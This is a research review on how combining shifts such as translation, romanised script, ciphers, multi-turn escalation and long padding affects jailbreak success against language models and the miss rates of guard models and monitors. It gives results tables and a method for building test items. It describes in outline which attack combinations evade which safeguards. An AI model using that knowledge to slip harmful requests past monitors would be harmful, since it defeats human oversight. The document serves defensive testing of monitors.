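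In 36 of the 108 combined cells, the jailbreak in another language beat both the jailbreak in English and the plain request in that language. This was much more common when the jailbreak worked less well in English. In four of the twelve pairings of a model with a jailbreak, the jailbreak succeeded on fewer than half of the English requests. For those four, adding a language beat both single shifts in 28 of 36 cells, compared with 8 of 72 for the other eight. The difference was smaller on a second set of 520 requests, at 25 of 36 cells compared with 22 of 72.

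This helps reconcile the two studies, because Addagada's jailbreak already worked 80 to 100% of the time in English, where Atil and colleagues also rarely found a gain. It also fits the advice to devote most of a test to pairs of shifts that a monitor handles well when each occurs alone.

Part of the pattern arises because rates already above 95% have little room to rise. But Atil and colleagues also describe a mechanism that could produce the gains. In English, Sonnet 4 usually identified the adversarial prompt as a trick and refused, but in Turkish it followed the same kind of prompt and gave instructions. Switching to Turkish seems to have prevented a safeguard that worked in English from detecting the jailbreak.

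The judge could also label an answer "invalid", and such answers don't count as unsafe. A low rate of unsafe answers in Swahili or Telugu may therefore mean that the model produced nonsense rather than refusing.

### Guard models on translated, mixed and romanised text

Guard models have had fewer tests of this kind. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) compared six guards on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that people translated into several languages. They also tested code-switching, where one sentence mixes several languages, and an attack that hides the harmful request among harmless questions in languages with little training data. The table gives F1 scores, with the second column averaged over the test languages:

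| Guard | English | One language throughout | Mixed languages | Among harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 8.7 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 62.8 | 81.8 | 45.6 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 36.0 | 45.6 | 2.4 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 51.9 | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 92.4 |

No guard did worse on requests that mixed languages (code-switching) than on requests in one language throughout, and WildGuard and DuoGuard did much better on the mixed ones. A code-switched request probably still contains some words that the guard handles well. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports a similar order on another dataset, where code-switched text fell between English and fully translated text in difficulty. A tester who wants a hard language level should therefore not assume that mixing languages is harder than using a single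 one.

Hiding the request among harmless questions reduced detection far more. Because MultiJail contains only harmful requests, F1 can be converted to a miss rate, but false alarms can't be measured. Llama Guard 3's miss rate rises from roughly 37% to 95%. However, this attack changes the language and adds harmless text at the same time. Yang and colleagues don't report the same arrangement with the surrounding questions in English, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

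A change of alphabet can make guards miss more unsafe prompts even when the language stays the same. Many people type Bangla in Latin letters, and *BanglaShield* (2026) tested guards on unsafe prompts in both forms. Switching from Bangla script to Latin letters raised PolyGuard's miss rate from 32.7% to 60.4% and IndicGuard's from 30.3% to 62.9%. Testing only Bangla script would therefore greatly underestimate how often these guards miss unsafe prompts typed in Latin letters.

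The same study trained classifiers on one written form and tested them on the others. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the classes:

| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed languages | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |

Training on one alphabet hardly helped with the other. Results were stable only when the training data included Latin-letter examples and examples in at least one of the other two forms.

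Results for other languages are mixed. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in Urdu, models were more consistent on text in Latin letters than in Urdu script. But this is weak evidence, because each condition used a different dataset, and one dataset was labeled for emotions rather than harm.

*Minionese* (2026) measured attack success on three target models and found that the effect of transliteration, which means writing a language in a different alphabet, depended on the original script. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99% of transliterated requests in Korean and in Hindi. For languages that already use Latin letters, the rate was close to zero on all three models. This second result is odd because transliteration should barely change a language like Scottish Gaelic, yet Llama answered 98% of requests that were only translated into it. A tester who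 saw this in a grid should read some of the prompts before concluding that transliteration protects against attacks.

Shan and colleagues come closest to a guard test that crosses jailbreaks with language. Their benchmark covers English and nine Southeast Asian languages:

| Guard | Plain English, missed | Plain translated, missed | Jailbreaks in all ten languages, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 41.2% | 50.4% | 59.0% |
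| OpenAI Moderation | 40.3% | 70.6% | 78.1% |

The misses seem to build up steadily, but the table has no separate result for English jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also use requests from different datasets than the plain prompts, which alone could explain a difference of eight points. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 41% of the plain English requests here, compared with 1% in the test by Bassani and Sanchez, so the choice of requests can matter much more than the shift. The team also put every prompt through Google Translate, including some in cipher, which probably broke some of the jailbreaks.

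Shan and colleagues trained their own guard on all ten languages and nine kinds of jailbreak, and it caught over 95% of the prompts of each kind. This shows that training on combined shifts can work, though only on combinations like those in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) crosses attack patterns with text transformations in its training data and covers 46 languages. It includes harmless examples in each language so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a language as a sign of harm. Its average miss rate across seven benchmarks is 9.5%, but this average doesn't show how well the guard handles any particular combination.

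### Why attack success is weak evidence about monitors

A combined attack can fail even if no monitor detects it, because the target model may refuse, be unable to read the request or give a poor answer. In Addagada's experiment, a prompt monitor would receive almost the same English text whatever the answer language, so its miss rate should hardly change. A response monitor would have to judge Arabic text, and the study doesn't show how well it would do.

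Even a combination that weakens the attack can make the whole system less safe. For a monitor that reads responses,

end-to-end failure rate = attack success rate × miss rate among the harmful answers.

In the last row of Addagada's table, attack success falls from 100% in English to 33% in Arabic. If the monitor missed 10% of harmful answers in English and 60% in Arabic (both invented numbers), end-to-end failure would rise from 10% to about 20%. At these attack success rates, the Arabic version causes more failures whenever the monitor's miss rate more than triples.

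The most successful combination in the table might also be among the easiest to catch. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 82% of the Bengali requests with the adversarial prompt, but that prompt contains a machine-optimised suffix, and WildGuard caught 98% of prompts with such suffixes in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. This assumes that WildGuard would also recognise the suffix next to Bengali text.

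*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), shows that a probe can still work in languages where the target model often fails to refuse harmful requests. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data and 43.9% in languages with little. The researchers scored the models' hidden states for harmfulness, using a direction calculated from the first group of languages. Even where refusal rates fell sharply, the score usually still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages.

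So the target's failure doesn't mean that a probe would fail to tell the requests apart. But the harmful scores also shifted downwards, so a probe with a fixed threshold could miss many harmful requests. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. In the threshold model, a shift like this uses up part of the margin, so a second shift causes far more misses than it would alone. Aziz and colleagues didn't add a second shift, so this prediction remains untested.

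*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) separates two reasons a guard might miss an encoded prompt: it can't decode the text, or it decodes the text but doesn't block it. Across 38 pairings of a guard with an encoding, the study's two guards almost never blocked a prompt they couldn't decode. They weren't blocking text just because it looked strange, as the smaller Granite Guardian model seemed to do with Morse code.

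In nine of the 38 pairings, the guard blocked nothing, so translating the request first couldn't add any misses. Translation could matter where the guard decodes the text, because it then has to judge a request in another language.

Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, measured attack success with and without a monitor in two languages. Their detector looks for prompt injections in English and Bangla, and all the test attacks belong to categories that it never saw in training. When it flags a document, the system warns the target model instead of blocking the document. Averaged over seven target models, the results were:

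| Language | Attack success, no detector | Attack success with detector | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.1% | 21.2% | 32% |
| Bangla | 26.0% | 20.2% | 22% |

Bangla is safer than English by the measure in the first column, but the detector helps less in Bangla. On one target, Qwen3.5-9B, it removed 74% of successful attacks in English and only 27% in Bangla. These figures depend on both how many attacks the detector missed and how the target responded to warnings. The detector caught 89% of attacks overall, so many of the remaining successful attacks probably came from documents it had flagged.

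Muhtadi and Tazwar also tested ciphers and emoji substitution, but averaged the results over both languages. Their data must therefore include results for encoded Bangla text, which the published tables don't show separately.

Translation seems not to affect a few monitors, but at least one of them was ignoring the translated text. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) used general-purpose models to check the actions of AI agents, and translated the user's request. Neither Gemini 3.8 Flash nor Claude Sonnet 5 showed a significant change in miss rate or false-alarm rate in any language tested. But when the researchers deleted the request, none of Gemini's verdicts on the 3,660 items changed, so it was judging only the record of the agent's actions. Combining the translation with another disguise of the request would therefore also show no effect, and would not test how well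 Gemini reads disguised text.

### What would settle the question

Measuring attack success and monitor miss rates on the same combined prompts, across many combinations, would show whether the two rise and fall together. If monitors mostly miss the combinations that also defeat the target model, attack studies can indicate where monitors are weak. If the two rates are unrelated, a low attack success rate is no reason to skip a combination when testing monitors.

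Atil and colleagues tested part of this combination. They trained small classifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, then tested them on answers to jailbreaks in all ten languages. One version missed 6% of other models' bad answers to plain requests, 1% of those to the logic jailbreak and 20% of those to the adversarial prompt. So the type of jailbreak affects a response monitor too. But these rates pool the languages, and the training and test answers come from the same 200 requests, which may make the test answers easier to classify.

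The labels from a red-teaming exercise could also help. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes 1,364 mostly Italian conversations in which students attacked a language model, with every technique in each conversation labelled. The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), about the same as the rate for one of the two techniques across all its combinations (31.1%).

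The researchers then asked GPT-5 to detect jailbreak attempts in 91 of the successful conversations. It missed 34%, or 22% when its instructions included their list of techniques. They break these misses down by the attacker's goal. Breaking them down by combination of techniques would require no new data, though with 91 conversations, each combination would have very few examples.

Bugnot and colleagues' prompts would make a better start, since they apply 132 pairs of rewritings to 520 requests, giving 68,640 prompts. A tester could run a guard on the prompts where both rewritings survived, and on the same requests with each rewriting alone. The most informative pairs may be ones that rarely work as attacks. Prompt injection combined with symbol substitution, translation, a cipher or paraphrasing kept both changes in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts but succeeded only 0.76% of the time.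 That success rate doesn't show whether a guard would catch nearly all of those prompts or almost none.

The test would also need harmless requests with the same pairs of changes. If the monitor reads responses, the tester would need enough harmful answers for each pair of changes, and these are hard to get when the target model rarely produces any.

Finally, the same prompts should be tested on a more capable target model. If it answers many requests that the older model garbled, the low attack success rate reflected the older model's limited capability.

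## Adding conversation turns and long context

A tester can translate or encode a request without changing anything else. The effect of spreading it over a conversation is harder to isolate, because extra turns usually change other things too. The text gets longer, the attacker gets more attempts and can react to each reply, and the request itself may change. When a multi-turn attack succeeds where a single prompt failed, any of these could be the reason.

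### Human attackers against automated ones

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defences that modify Llama 3 8B to make it harder to jailbreak. Experienced red teamers (people who look for ways around a model's safeguards) attacked the models through a chat window, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers compared these human attacks with six automated single-turn attacks, counting the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

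On three of the defences, the humans' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. On the fourth, a closed model called CYGNET, the humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests. The 0% success rate for automated attacks on CYGNET comes from its developers' paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

The humans had other advantages besides extra turns. Up to three people tried each request, for up to 30 minutes each. They could read the replies, change their approach and adjust how random the model's answers were. The automated attacks ran with default settings, though two of them had access to the model's weights, which the humans didn't. Isolating the effect of turns would require giving the same people the same time but only one message per conversation, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. About 92% of the successful human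 attacks took more than one turn, but people could choose how many turns to use, so this doesn't show that they needed more than one.

*One-Shot is Enough* (2025) suggests that multi-turn attacks often don't need multiple turns to succeed. It converts human-written multi-turn attacks into single prompts, which succeeded up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. But the conversion also formats the text as a list or something like code, which may itself confuse safeguards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns.

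Li and colleagues published 537 conversations in which an attack succeeded, and other researchers now use them as test items. Each is labeled only with its main tactic, even if the attacker combined several, so the labels don't show which combinations worked. Researchers also can't use the set to estimate how often a typical attempt succeeds, because it contains no failed attacks.

### The same content in one message or several

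In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a cipher that swaps key words for harmless ones, then sent the same content either in one message or split across several. They labelled 382 tests by hand, on eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. On average, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% across several.

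Although these averages are similar, some attacks worked in only one of the two formats. Gibbs and colleagues call the share of successful attacks that did so "prompting structure asymmetry". On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful attacks worked only over several messages and 8.3% worked only in a single message. On GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only in a single message and none worked only over several messages.

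The Opus figures are weaker evidence than they appear. They are consistent with a total of 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only over several messages and one worked only in a single message. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

The team also ran each prompt only once per format, although a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try. Suppose the format has no effect and every attack works half the time. Among attacks that succeed in at least one format, a third would work only as a single message, a third only over several messages, and a third in both, so randomness alone would produce an asymmetry of 67%. A tester should therefore run each version several times and check whether the two formats disagree more often than repeats of the same format do.

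Some of the tests also asked for the answer in a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. This crosses turns with encoding:

| Tests included | Answer format | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Plain | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| All | Caesar cipher | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| Only those the model understood | Plain | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| Only those the model understood | Caesar cipher | 38.6% | 54.1% |

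Across all tests, the two shifts barely interact. The adding rule predicts 23.0% for the combination, and the observed rate is 23.7%. Among the tests that the model understood, the observed rate is 54.1%, higher than the 41.6% predicted by the multiplying rule (applied to failed attacks) and the 43.5% predicted by the log-odds rule. The shifts compound only when misunderstood prompts are excluded, which suggests that more capable models could be more vulnerable to this combination.

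However, the filter removes different prompts from each cell, so the cells no longer contain matched items. The cells are also small enough that a ten-point gap could be due to chance.

### Guardrails with and without the conversation history

Gibbs and colleagues also ran Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and a simpler guardrail of their own, "LLM Judge", on the ciphered prompts. Each used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to classify messages. On the multi-turn attacks, each guardrail checked either one message at a time or the whole conversation so far. An attack counted as blocked if the guardrail flagged any message.

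| Guardrail | One message, missed | Several messages without history, missed | Several messages with history, missed | Harmless ciphered requests flagged | Harmless requests with toxic words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 51.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

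With GPT-3.5, both guardrails missed more attacks when they could see the conversation history, although the history should let them piece the request together. With GPT-4, NeMo missed no multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation. The Judge on GPT-4 was much better at telling attacks from harmless conversations, except when a harmless request contained toxic words, as in a question about preventing domestic abuse.

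In seven of the eight comparisons, the guardrails missed fewer attacks spread over several messages than attacks contained in one. Against the target models, however, attacks spread over several messages succeeded slightly more often. Attack success would therefore have been a poor predictor of which format of attack the guardrails missed more often.

Part of the guardrails' advantage comes from the counting rule. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of flagging each of ten messages, it will flag at least one of them 97% of the time. The rule also produces more false alarms in long conversations. A monitor with a 0.5% false-alarm rate per message would flag 22% of harmless 50-message conversations if its errors were independent. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations. A tester comparing short and long conversations should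 therefore set the threshold by the share of harmless conversations flagged rather than by the false-alarm rate per message.

All the false-alarm rates in the table come from multi-turn prompts, and the study doesn't separate them by whether the guardrail was given the conversation history. The rates therefore can't show whether splitting a harmless request across turns, or including the history, makes a false alarm more likely.

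### Turns crossed with language

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, crossed the number of turns with the language of the answer. They wrote each of 4,136 harmful instructions in six variants, asking for an answer in a Caesar cipher, Welsh or Tamil, in either one turn or several. These are the attack success rates they report for five models:

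| Model | Cipher, one turn | Cipher, several | Welsh, one turn | Welsh, several | Tamil, one turn | Tamil, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 27% | 61% | 30% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% | 40% | 84% | 72% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 21% | 11% | 8% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 43% | 48% | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4 preview | 42% | 48% | 58% | 4% | 19% | 3% |

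Splitting the request over several turns helped the attacker on three of the five models with the cipher, but hurt the attacker on all five with Welsh answers. On GPT-4, it raised the attacker's success rate from 42% to 48% with the cipher but cut it from 58% to 4% with Welsh. This is a crossover interaction, so no change of scale would remove it. A tester who had measured the effect of several turns only with the cipher would have predicted the wrong direction for Welsh.

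The low multi-turn rates may reflect failures to decode the request as well as refusals, because the scoring gives zero to both. A model may lose track of an instruction that arrives in pieces. In a separate part of the study, models properly understood only 45% of text instructions in Welsh and Tamil. The grid also has no column for plain English answers, so it lacks the baseline needed for a reference prediction.

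As in Addagada's experiment, the language shift affects mainly the answer, so it would barely test a monitor that reads only prompts.

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski translated 47 single-turn requests and 55 conversations into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They tested seven models from several companies on these, with English as the baseline. On single-turn requests, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. In conversations, even the most resistant model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time in English and 41.8% in Kiswahili.

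This gap can't measure the effect of adding turns because the two sets contain different requests. The single-turn requests are plain, while the conversations come from the successful human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected, so they include tactics that had already worked on another model.

Marx and Dunaiski then had native speakers correct the translations and continue the conversations themselves. The table shows the rate of harmful answers:

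| Language | Scripted, machine-translated | Human attacker | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |

The study attributes the gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu to better translation, but success also rose by 15.3 points in English, where no translation was needed. Unlike the scripts, the human attackers could react to each reply, and this alone could explain the gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu. The study's conclusion also reports those gains as 28.6% and 30.6%, while the rates in its table give relative increases of about 27% and 26%.

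The set of models seems to have changed too. The scripted averages fit results pooled over all seven models, while the human attackers tested only three, which didn't include Claude 3.5 Haiku. Poor translation probably still mattered, because the scripted isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations produced more irrelevant or garbled answers. But measuring its effect would require running the same fixed conversations on the same models in both machine and human translations.

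### Length against escalation

A multi-turn jailbreak might succeed because the conversation is long, or because each turn prepares for the next. In *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of making the same request. They asked directly, repeated the request with minor rewording after each refusal, or started from a harmless related topic and gradually escalated. The last two methods produced conversations of similar length.

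| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request raised the success rate by only two to six points, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62. Repeated requests in the same conversation don't act like independent attempts. On Llama 3, just two independent attempts, each with a 34% chance of success, would have given a success rate of 56%, compared with the 37% observed.

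A second experiment complicates the conclusion that length doesn't matter. It put a series of auxiliary questions before the harmful request and varied how harmful they were. On Llama 3, adding mild questions raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 46%. The rate was 48% when the questions' harmfulness varied in random order and 82% when it rose steadily. On Vicuna-7B, mild questions worked as well as escalating ones (both 96%), and random order did far worse (24%).

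A "long conversation" level in a test grid therefore needs to specify what fills the extra turns.

### Equal attempts and equal judges

Some multi-turn attacks also search harder than others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, took five published attacks and ran each with its original budget, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with a requirement that three judges all agree that the attack had succeeded. This table shows the success rates against GPT-4o:

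| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

Crescendo ranks fourth with its original budget and judge, but first with equal budgets and stricter judging. ActorBreaker loses more than half its success rate when it can't restart, and Foot-in-the-Door's success depends mainly on a lenient judge.

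The drop for Foot-in-the-Door matters because Li, Wulianghai and colleagues use it as the escalation method in their first experiment. They report 71% success on GPT-4o, compared with 18% for repeating the request. If their judge was as lenient as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge, much of that advantage could come from lenient judging.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the parts of the attacks one at a time, starting with Crescendo. Replacing the part that writes the prompts reduced success the most. Changing how the attack revises a failed prompt, or how it decides whether to retry, restart or stop, had a smaller effect. The two attacks that did best under controlled conditions both write each message after reading the previous reply, which may partly explain their success. But their prompt writers differ from the others in additional ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of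 these differences.

The advantage of multi-turn attacks could plausibly come mostly from repeated sampling. If a single prompt works 10% of the time, ten independent attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time. An attack with 50 exchanges may therefore succeed more often than a single prompt even if the conversation itself doesn't help.

Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they ran complete attacks up to 15 times per request. Crescendo's prompt writer, which follows one fixed strategy with random variation, eventually matched XTeaming's, which draws on a pool of different strategies. So repeated sampling can replace a deliberate variety of strategies. Both methods are multi-turn, though, so this doesn't show that repeated single prompts would match a conversation. The weak results from repeating a request are some evidence that they wouldn't, but those attempts came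 after refusals in the same conversation, and starting a new conversation each time might work better.

A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks allows both the same number of attempts and judges the same number of replies per attempt. *SEMA* (2026) does this by judging only the final reply and reporting success for each number of attempts allowed. Judging every reply would give multi-turn attacks more chances to succeed.

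The following conditions would separate most of what turns bring:

| Condition | Compare with | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| One message, sent in several fresh conversations | One message, sent once | Extra attempts |
| Request after harmless turns on another subject | Request alone | Added length |
| Request split over several messages | Same text in one message | Splitting |
| Fixed conversation that builds up to the request | Harmless turns of the same length, then the request | Escalation |
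| Attacker who reads each reply | Fixed conversation with the same number of exchanges | Adaptation |

All but the last can use fixed text, so they are the easiest to cross with language or encoding. An adaptive attacker will receive different replies in Swahili and in English, so the conversations will diverge in content as well as language. The target's replies can cause a similar problem even when the attacker's messages are fixed. If the monitor reads the whole conversation, a tester should store one set of replies and show the same transcript to every monitor.

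### Monitors on long transcripts

Added length can hurt a monitor even when nobody is adapting the attack. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 configurations of guard models. Here are five of them at the shortest and longest lengths, about 250 and 32,000 words:

| Guard | Harmful missed, short | Harmful missed, long | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long |
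|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.6% | 99.9% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 33.9% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 12.1% | 66.6% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 11.6% | 55.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 16.3% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |

Across all 15 configurations, the miss rate rose by an average of 50 points. Most of the guards became more likely to label everything safe, but WildGuard's false alarms rose because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length were not valid verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted each as an error. Anyone deploying the guard would have to decide how to handle invalid outputs, so the tester should report them separately.

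The team also filled long inputs with copies of the same harmful sample, to test whether the guards struggled with the length itself or with the small share of harmful text. Average recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with these copies and from 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral text. Diluting the harmful text therefore seems to cause most of the drop, as it did for the Gemini probe that averaged over all tokens. The repeated copies also give the guards more evidence of harm, so this test may understate the effect of length alone.

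Chen and colleagues examined the problem inside six of the guards and found that, as the neutral text grew, the guard's attention to the harmful part fell by a factor of three to five, and its score for "unsafe" fell relative to its score for "safe". The threshold model describes this loss of margin. A translated or encoded request that a guard only just catches in a short prompt should therefore be among the first it misses in a long one. The published averages don't test this prediction, because they pool all the samples at each length.

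A good context length for testing is one at which the guard still catches most plain harmful requests. For WildGuard, that is about 1,000 words, where it missed 24% of harmful samples, compared with 86% at 4,000 words.

The team's simplest remedy is to cut the input into chunks and check each one. With settings chosen by length, this improved the six guards' average result by 22%. But chunking suits a harmful request that sits in one place. If an attacker splits the request over many turns, each chunk may look harmless, and a monitor that reads the whole conversation might do better. The test should therefore treat padding and splitting as separate levels, with at least one cell that combines them. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe attacks that divide a request over separate sessions, so a monitor limited to one session can't piece it together.

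Some monitors lose no accuracy on long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors of AI agents, on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. In the condition designed to help the monitors most, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of accuracy as the transcripts grew, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to nine points. The average across all seven is a smooth decline that describes none of them well, and their results on short transcripts didn't predict which two would decline. In a condition without that help, accuracy was near chance (50%) at every length.

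Length can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that in its version of CoSafe, a set of test conversations, all 750 harmful sessions have three turns and all 1,050 harmless ones have one. Turn count alone therefore separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. When every session had three turns, one of the study's scores had an AUROC of 0.08, so it usually ranked harmless sessions as more dangerous than harmful ones. Before attributing a monitor's performance to what the conversations contain, a tester should check how well turn count alone would do, and give the harmful and harmless sessions in each cell the same range of lengths.

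## Building test items in which every shift is present

Many of the earlier experiments are hard to interpret because different cells contain different requests, or because one of the shifts was lost from the finished text. A tester can avoid both problems by starting from one plain request, the seed, and turning it into an item for every cell, so that the items differ only in their shifts. Broomfield and colleagues built their dataset this way. They treat two items as linked if they have the same meaning and are equally harmful.

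The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the seed in plain English, and have two people check it against the monitor's written policy.
2. Write a harmless seed to pair with it, on the same subject and of similar length.
3. Put both seeds through the same transformations in a fixed order, and save the text after every step.
4. Check that each finished item contains every intended shift, keeps its meaning, and is as harmful or harmless as its seed. Then check whether the target model understands it.
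5. If an item has lost a shift, its meaning or its harmfulness, redo the step that went wrong. If it still fails after a set number of tries, drop that pair of seeds from every cell, and report how many items failed in each cell.

Combined items will probably fail most often, so dropping the pair from every cell keeps the comparison fair. Items that the target model can't understand stay in the test, because they still show whether the monitor can catch them.

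### Fixing the order of the transformations

Each transformation works on the output of the one before, so a later step can undo an earlier one or have nothing left to work on. When Bugnot and colleagues chained pairs of rewritings, encrypting a request and then paraphrasing it usually failed to preserve both changes. Both changes survived much more often when one of the rewritings added false claims about what is acceptable, in about 420 of 520 prompts on average.

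A sensible default is to change the content first and the format last. The tester adds any story or role-play, translates the text, adds typos, encodes it, and then places it in a long document or splits it over several turns. The tester also has to decide how much of the text each shift covers, such as whether to translate the surrounding story as well as the request.

Broomfield and colleagues give a harmless example of a word-substitution cipher in which "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse", with a key that pairs the new words with the old ones. If someone translated the coded sentence but not the key, the words in the sentence would no longer match those in the key.

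The tester can choose the order in which to apply the shifts by running a small pilot with harmless seeds and counting how many items keep every shift under each order. The tester should do this before anyone runs the monitor, because keeping the order that causes the most misses would turn the test into a search for attacks. If attackers might plausibly use another order, it can have its own cell.

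Ordinary code should do the encoding wherever possible. Bugnot and colleagues' cipher came from a language model, so the output could vary from run to run and contain mistakes.

### Checking that every shift survived

Simple programs can check for most shifts. To check an encoding, the tester decodes the item and compares the result with the text saved before encoding. The two should match exactly. A language-identification program can then check the language of the decoded text, though it may be unreliable on very short requests. Checking length and number of turns only requires counting.

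Story framing, role-play and paraphrasing are harder to check because no program can reverse them. On 266 prompts that Bugnot and colleagues labelled by hand, their language-model classifiers were right 91.67% of the time on average. An item with two such shifts needs two correct verdicts, and if the errors are independent, both will be right for about 84% of items. All 266 prompts came from the same harmful request, so accuracy on other requests could differ.

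When some items in a combined cell lose one of their shifts, the cell's results usually look too much like those of a single-shift cell. Suppose a monitor misses 60% of Swahili requests in Base64, but a fifth of the items in that cell have lost their encoding, and the monitor misses only 15% of those. The measured miss rate would be 51%, which understates how much the two shifts compound.

If a monitor reads responses, the shift must be present in the response too. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested language models that can fetch web pages. When they translated only the fetched page, 83 to 98% of the answers were still in English, depending on the group of models. When they explicitly told the models to answer in the page's language, 97.4% of answers were in a language other than English. Without that instruction,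 a test of response monitors in Igbo would mostly have measured their performance in English.

### Checking meaning

Translation is the step most likely to change what a request means. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers rated 945 prompts from MultiJail in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Although human translators had produced the dataset, the raters judged 40 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% of the prompts were flawed. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

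If a translation error turns a harmful request into a question about warming a car, the monitor is right to let it through, but the tester will record a miss, which makes the monitor look worse. The target model will give a harmless answer, which lowers the attack success rate and makes the model look safer.

One automatic check is to have a language model compare each translation with the original. Nawal and colleagues used two such judges, which accepted between 86.5% and 100% of the translated requests, depending on the judge and language. They then repeated their analysis on only the translations that passed the strictest filter. Translating harmful requests into Igbo made the models 27.5 percentage points more likely to fetch the page on the full set and 23.3 points more likely on the filtered set, so the main finding didn't depend on bad translations. A tester can likewise report miss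 rates for both the full and filtered sets.

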